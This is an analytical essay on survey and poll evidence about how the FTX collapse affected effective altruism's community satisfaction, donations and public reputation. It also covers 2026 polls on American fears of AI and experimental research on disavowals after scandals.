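Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the movement's EA Survey, had opened the 2022 edition before FTX failed. In December it added questions about the collapse, working with CEA, one of the organisations respondents were asked to rate. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 1,312 people answered before the survey closed on 1 January 2023. They could have read the November statements, but Bostrom's apology and TIME's report that leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried came later.

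| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| It gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| It gave me concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| It gave me concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy | 25% |
| The community has responded well so far | 47% |
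| The community should spend significant time reflecting on the crisis, at the cost of other priorities | 47% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 39% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with effective altruism publicly | 38% |

Only 21 per cent disagreed that the community had responded well, and about a third took no side. This is the closest anyone came to asking members about the response itself. The result looks good, but "the community" covers Hubinger's post, the forum arguments and the leaders' statements together. When Rethink Priorities asked separately about public figures and leaders, excluding FTX and Alameda employees, 31 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in them.

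Two-thirds of respondents said the crisis had not given them concerns about the movement's principles. That fits the November statements, which had told members that Bankman-Fried had abandoned those principles, but members probably believed in the principles already.

The most engaged members were less worried than others about the philosophy but more worried about the organisations and their leaders. They trusted Open Philanthropy more than less engaged members did, and trusted CEA less. They were also the most likely to know who had vouched for Bankman-Fried, so a statement that left this out may have reassured them least. But they had more to lose, which could explain their worry even if the statements had no effect on it.

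Members who prioritized long-term risks such as AI reported fewer concerns than those who cared most about global poverty and mental health, and were more likely to say that the community had responded well. They might have been expected to be angrier, since FTX's money had gone largely to their causes. Perhaps they were more willing to forgive, or perhaps members who cared about poverty already disliked the movement's direction and saw the scandal as confirmation.

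### How far satisfaction fell

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, once for the present and once as they remembered it at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. CEA summarised these results in June 2023, in *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, as part of its argument that the crash had not affected sentiment "very much" overall. According to a reply beneath it, satisfaction had fallen for 43 per cent of the 951 people who answered both questions, stayed the same for 53 per cent and risen for 4 per cent. Two-thirds of those whose score fell dropped by one point.

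Another reader thought half a point was a big drop, because people who choose to belong to something and answer its surveys rarely score it below 7. The reader is right that low scores are rare, since someone whose satisfaction is 3 out of 10 has usually left.

The second round, in which 398 people took part between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, is less encouraging. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reports that average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 just after the collapse to 6.77, and that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also declined a little. Of the respondents, 46 per cent agreed that they would like the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 26 per cent disagreed. Another question found that 41 per cent agreed the movement had "a vacuum of leadership" and 22 per cent disagreed.

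This survey also shows that people's memories of their past satisfaction are unreliable. Respondents whom the researchers could trace in both rounds rated their satisfaction at 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. That half-point gap is about as large as the whole drop after FTX, which is also based on respondents' memories. Rethink Priorities suggests that when asked about the period "shortly after" the collapse, people may have thought of a later low point, when they had learned more. If so, satisfaction kept falling after the condemnations, during the months when Effective Ventures' staff were not free to talk.

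A commenter on CEA's summary said their trust had suffered because leaders stopped communicating after the crisis broke, citing legal reasons the commenter found implausible, and because no major change seemed to follow. *I'm less approving of the EA community now than before* names a particular distancing statement, MacAskill's thread, as a cause, which members rarely did. These are anecdotes, but both people objected to how leaders had handled the scandal as well as to the scandal itself.

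Answers to the survey's open question were consistent with this. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 20 per cent listed leadership as very important, including complaints about accountability and openness, and 13 per cent listed FTX. In the same group, 22 per cent listed how the movement chooses its causes and 19 per cent listed problems of diversity and inclusion. FTX was therefore one grievance among several a year later, though some of the complaints about leaders were probably also about FTX.

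In the same round, 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and only 6 per cent said they had permanently stopped promoting them. This is the best available measure of the habit Matt Reardon complained about, although it covers what people call the work, not what they call themselves. It suggests that dropping the label was common and that most people who did so had not changed their minds. People who had left EA altogether would not have seen the survey.

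In 2024, average satisfaction in the full survey was 7.11, compared with 7.16 for the whole of 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The difference is too small to mean much. People who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25. New members can keep the average steady while older ones stay disappointed or leave, so a steady average does not show that anyone's trust recovered.

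### Newsletters, pledges and donors

People's actions are better evidence than their memories of how they felt. In October 2023 a forum member collected public statistics on effective altruism in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023). The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month. New Giving What We Can pledges were about 70 per cent below the 2022 rate. The number of people giving each month through EA Funds, a platform for donating to the movement's causes, had grown year on year in every month since 2017, but it began shrinking in December 2022 and was about 20 per cent down by the following September. Visits to the movement's introductory page reached their lowest level since 2017.

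The timing is striking, but several other things happened at about the same time. MacAskill's book had brought a burst of publicity in summer 2022, so the months before the collapse were unusually good. An employee of 80,000 Hours made this point in reply and reported that the charity's figures had dipped early in 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. Markets had also fallen, and many of the movement's larger donors had made their money in technology or finance. FTX had also been paying for some of the outreach.

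According to the analysis, a return to normal growth would not alone explain the decline, because the newsletter would still have gained readers, only more slowly. A commenter added that the public discovered AI in 2023, so a movement known for worrying about AI should have been growing quickly. On that view, even flat numbers would be a loss compared with the growth the movement should have had.

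The head of Giving What We Can accepted that FTX had done more damage than most members realised, but thought the analysis overstated it. He also disclosed that the board of Effective Ventures, as part of its legal response, had told his team to pause its giving-season campaigns around the time of the crisis. Most people pledge at the end of the year, so the organisation's own caution may explain part of the missing 70 per cent. The pause cannot explain why pledges were still low the following summer. He attributed that to the most committed donors, who usually persuade their friends to pledge but had become less willing to do so. These donors had followed the news about FTX most closely.

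The newsletter's losses combine people who unsubscribed with people who never signed up. Separate figures would be more informative, but nobody had published them. According to the analysis, a wave of cancellations would suggest disillusionment, while a shortage of sign-ups could simply mean less money for advertising.

The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that the decline has since reversed. It says participation grew by 20 to 25 per cent at every level of involvement in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent, after "moderate decreases" in 2023 and 2024. It also reports holding its largest EA Global conference yet without lowering its admission bar. Growth of that size would undo an earlier fall of 17 to 20 per cent, so whether participation has passed its old peak depends on how large the decreases were.

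The recovery began while CEA was trying to speak more openly about the movement, but CEA was also recruiting hard and had conceded that its brand work achieved little with outsiders. The growth shows that the scandals did not permanently put people off, but it is poor evidence that any particular way of talking about them worked.

### Who had heard of effective altruism at all

The first difficulty in measuring effective altruism's reputation outside the movement is finding people who know enough about it to have an opinion. Some people claim to have heard of it when they haven't, because they don't want to look ignorant and both words in the name are familiar. In a 2025 survey, 8 per cent of American adults said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase that Rethink Priorities had invented. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who recognise the name "effective altruism"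 to explain it in their own words. Under its strictest test, an answer counts only if it clearly refers to a core idea or a figure associated with the movement. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes the first of these polls, from the spring before FTX failed.

| Fieldwork | US adults polled | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed a looser check | Passed the strictest check |
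|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | n/a | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | n/a | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The checks changed between rounds, so the small fall in the last column may not be real, but the table does rule out a surge in public awareness after the scandal. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with the movement and that 81 per cent of those approved of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) explains that the first figure is far too high because YouGov asked 1,000 people whether they knew the term and did not check their answers.

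People who really know the movement mostly like it. In *Pulse 2024*, the report on that year's poll, 51 per cent of those who passed the strictest check of whether they knew it felt positive and 38 per cent negative. In the 2025 round, 65 to 70 per cent were positive and 20 to 28 per cent negative, depending on the check. The samples are small, though, since one per cent of 5,600 people is 56, and Rethink Priorities does not consider the change between the two years reliable.

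In 2025, Rethink Priorities found that, among people who passed the strictest check, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But people who know of both FTX and the movement probably read more news about technology and finance, and may have seen other criticisms there. Rethink Priorities did not ask whether these people had seen any of the condemnations, so the survey cannot show whether a disavowal softened their view.

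Earlier interviews with students gave similar results. Between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX's collapse was recent news, interviewers asked them what effective altruism meant and where they had heard of it. Of the 233 who had heard of it, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. CEA took this as good news. A commenter objected that the question was poorly suited to the purpose, since a student who thought less of the movement because of FTX might still answer that a friend had told them about it. Asking what concerns, if any, they had about effective altruism would have been a better test.

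A more important gap for the AI safety community is that national polls reach few of the people whose opinions decide whether a researcher gets a job or a campaigner gets a meeting. A reader asked CEA whether anyone had surveyed machine-learning researchers, Bay Area technology workers or academics in relevant fields, who are likely to know the movement without belonging to it. Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, did not know of any plan to survey them. CEA had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX.

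In the 2025 survey, only 1 to 2 per cent of people recognised Bostrom's name, about the same share as recognised MacAskill's or an invented person's. If CEA's paragraph about Bostrom's email changed anyone's opinion of effective altruism, it mostly changed the opinions of people already in the movement.

### Fear of AI without effective altruism

Although the public has not heard of the movement, most Americans share its best-known fear, that AI could destroy humanity. Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults, which Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, which add up to the 63 per cent in the headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's finding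 that 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing.

Anyone who calls the risk "moderate" may mean something mild, and leaving that group out lowers the figure to 37 per cent. Wording matters a good deal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of people were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, held between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent said human extinction from AI was likely. Only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. Many people will agree that the danger exists without letting it affect their vote.

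These fears cannot depend much on what the public thinks of effective altruism. If 2 per cent of adults know what the movement is, and all of them fear AI, they account for 2 of Politico's 63 percentage points. The other 61 come from people whose fears came from elsewhere, perhaps from AI companies' leaders, films or using a chatbot.

Citing the Politico poll, Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. The poll cannot show an increase, because it has no earlier round to compare with and Public First conducted its interviews just as the campaign was getting started. It does show that the public was already worried at that point, so blaming the worry on an obscure movement was always going to be difficult.

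The two could still be linked in ways a national poll would miss. Effective altruist donors paid for much of the early research on AI risk, and some of the warnings that reach the public came from that research. A scandal that led a safety organisation to lose its grants, or made officials unwilling to meet its staff, might weaken those warnings years later without changing public opinion of the movement. The attacks of September 2026 and the coverage that followed may also have made effective altruism better known, but the most recent of these awareness polls is from the spring of 2025.

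In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities read a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, and 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports attitudes to AI from the same survey. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the people who like the movement's ideas are also the ones who fear AI, but the description itself would produce some overlap because it mentions AI as one of the movement's concerns.

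### What experiments say about disavowals

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied disavowal in laboratory experiments. Student groups, job applicants and fast-food chains, the subjects of this research, are very different from a social movement, but the experiments help explain some of what happened.

*The "Black Sheep Effect"* (José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens, 1988) reports three experiments in which people judged likeable and unlikeable members of their own group and of another group. They rated likeable members of their own group above likeable outsiders, and unlikeable members below unlikeable outsiders. The researchers named this the black sheep effect and found it only when the behaviour was relevant to how members saw their group. They explained this by proposing that a bad member threatens the others' idea of who they are.

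This helps explain why some effective altruists were so harsh about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's fury can be explained without a public relations motive, because people who care about a group tend to be angriest with those who disgrace it. So strong language doesn't prove accountability, since a person can be sincerely angry and still leave out their own part in the story. The experiments did not test whether outsiders think better of a group that condemns its own members.

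Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout (2006) studied consumers in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* and found that a scandal at one company was more likely to damage a whole category of products when people saw the company as typical of it. Denying the same problem helped a competitor if people had already begun to suspect it, but otherwise made them think worse of the competitor.

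The finding fits PauseAI's position fairly well. Commentators had already called Moreno-Gama one of its activists, so PauseAI had little to lose by denying it. Effective altruists needed to answer people in technology and politics who had already connected them to Bankman-Fried. But in 2025, only 16 per cent of Americans had heard of FTX and about 1 per cent knew what effective altruism was, so a loud public denial would mostly have introduced people to the link. This is a reasonable justification for saying little to the general public, but not to members, who already knew.

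Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2004) compared denial with apology in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Participants watched a recorded job interview in which an accountant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. Some heard that she had not known the rules well enough, and others that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust when she was accused of incompetence, and a denial restored more when she was accused of dishonesty. People seem to accept that someone can learn the rules, but to treat a single admitted lie as a sign of bad character.

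An apology worked better if later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, and a denial worked better if it showed that she was innocent. Leaders who say little and are then contradicted by a magazine do worst. MacAskill and his colleagues had poor judgement to admit, which is the kind of fault an apology repairs. But TIME's sources alleged that they had been told Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had vouched for him anyway, which sounds more like a failure of honesty. The experiment suggests that they had a strong incentive to admit poor judgement and avoid discussing the warnings. They more or less did so, although their lawyers' advice would have led them to do the same.

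*The Tarnished Star* (Brinson and Benoit, 1999), a study of the oil company Texaco, describes another option for companies, which it calls separation. After a recording emerged of executives disparaging Black employees, Texaco's chairman condemned the executives, treated them as exceptions to the company's values and punished them. A case study cannot show that separation works better than an apology. Separation also requires someone with the power to punish. Effective altruists could say that Bankman-Fried was an exception, but they could not fire him, and by then he had already resigned from FTX.

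All of this research is old, and many psychological findings from that period shrank or disappeared when other teams repeated the studies, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

### A comparison that could separate them

To measure the effect of a disavowal, researchers would have to tell some people about both the scandal and the disavowal, and others about the scandal alone. They could do this with people who have never heard of effective altruism. Everyone would read the same accurate account of FTX, including Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement. One group would read nothing more. A second would also read a condemnation based on the movement's principles, like CEA's. A third would read that he was never really an effective altruist. A fourth would read a statement admitting which of the movement's ideas he shared, naming who vouched for him and describing what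 has changed.

Everyone would rate how honest the movement is, whether they would give to one of its charities, and how worried they are about AI. Since all four groups know about the fraud, any difference between the first group and the others would come from the statements. Half of each group would then read that leaders had received warnings in 2018, and answer again. If the frank statement holds up better after that news than the condemnation does, that would be evidence that candour protects a reputation. If the frank statement does worse both before and after the news, the commenter who advised effective altruists to present themselves purely as victims was right about the public.

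The study would need only about 3,200 people. Four versions of the reading, each with and without the later news, make eight groups. Each group needs about 400 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Rethink Priorities has polled more than 3,200 people in each of its last two rounds.

Strangers reading about a movement they will never join are a poor substitute for members who lost a grant, so CEA could run a second test for members. The next time it has bad news to report, it could write a short condemnation and a full explanation, both true, send each to a random half of its newsletter subscribers, and count how many people in each half cancel.
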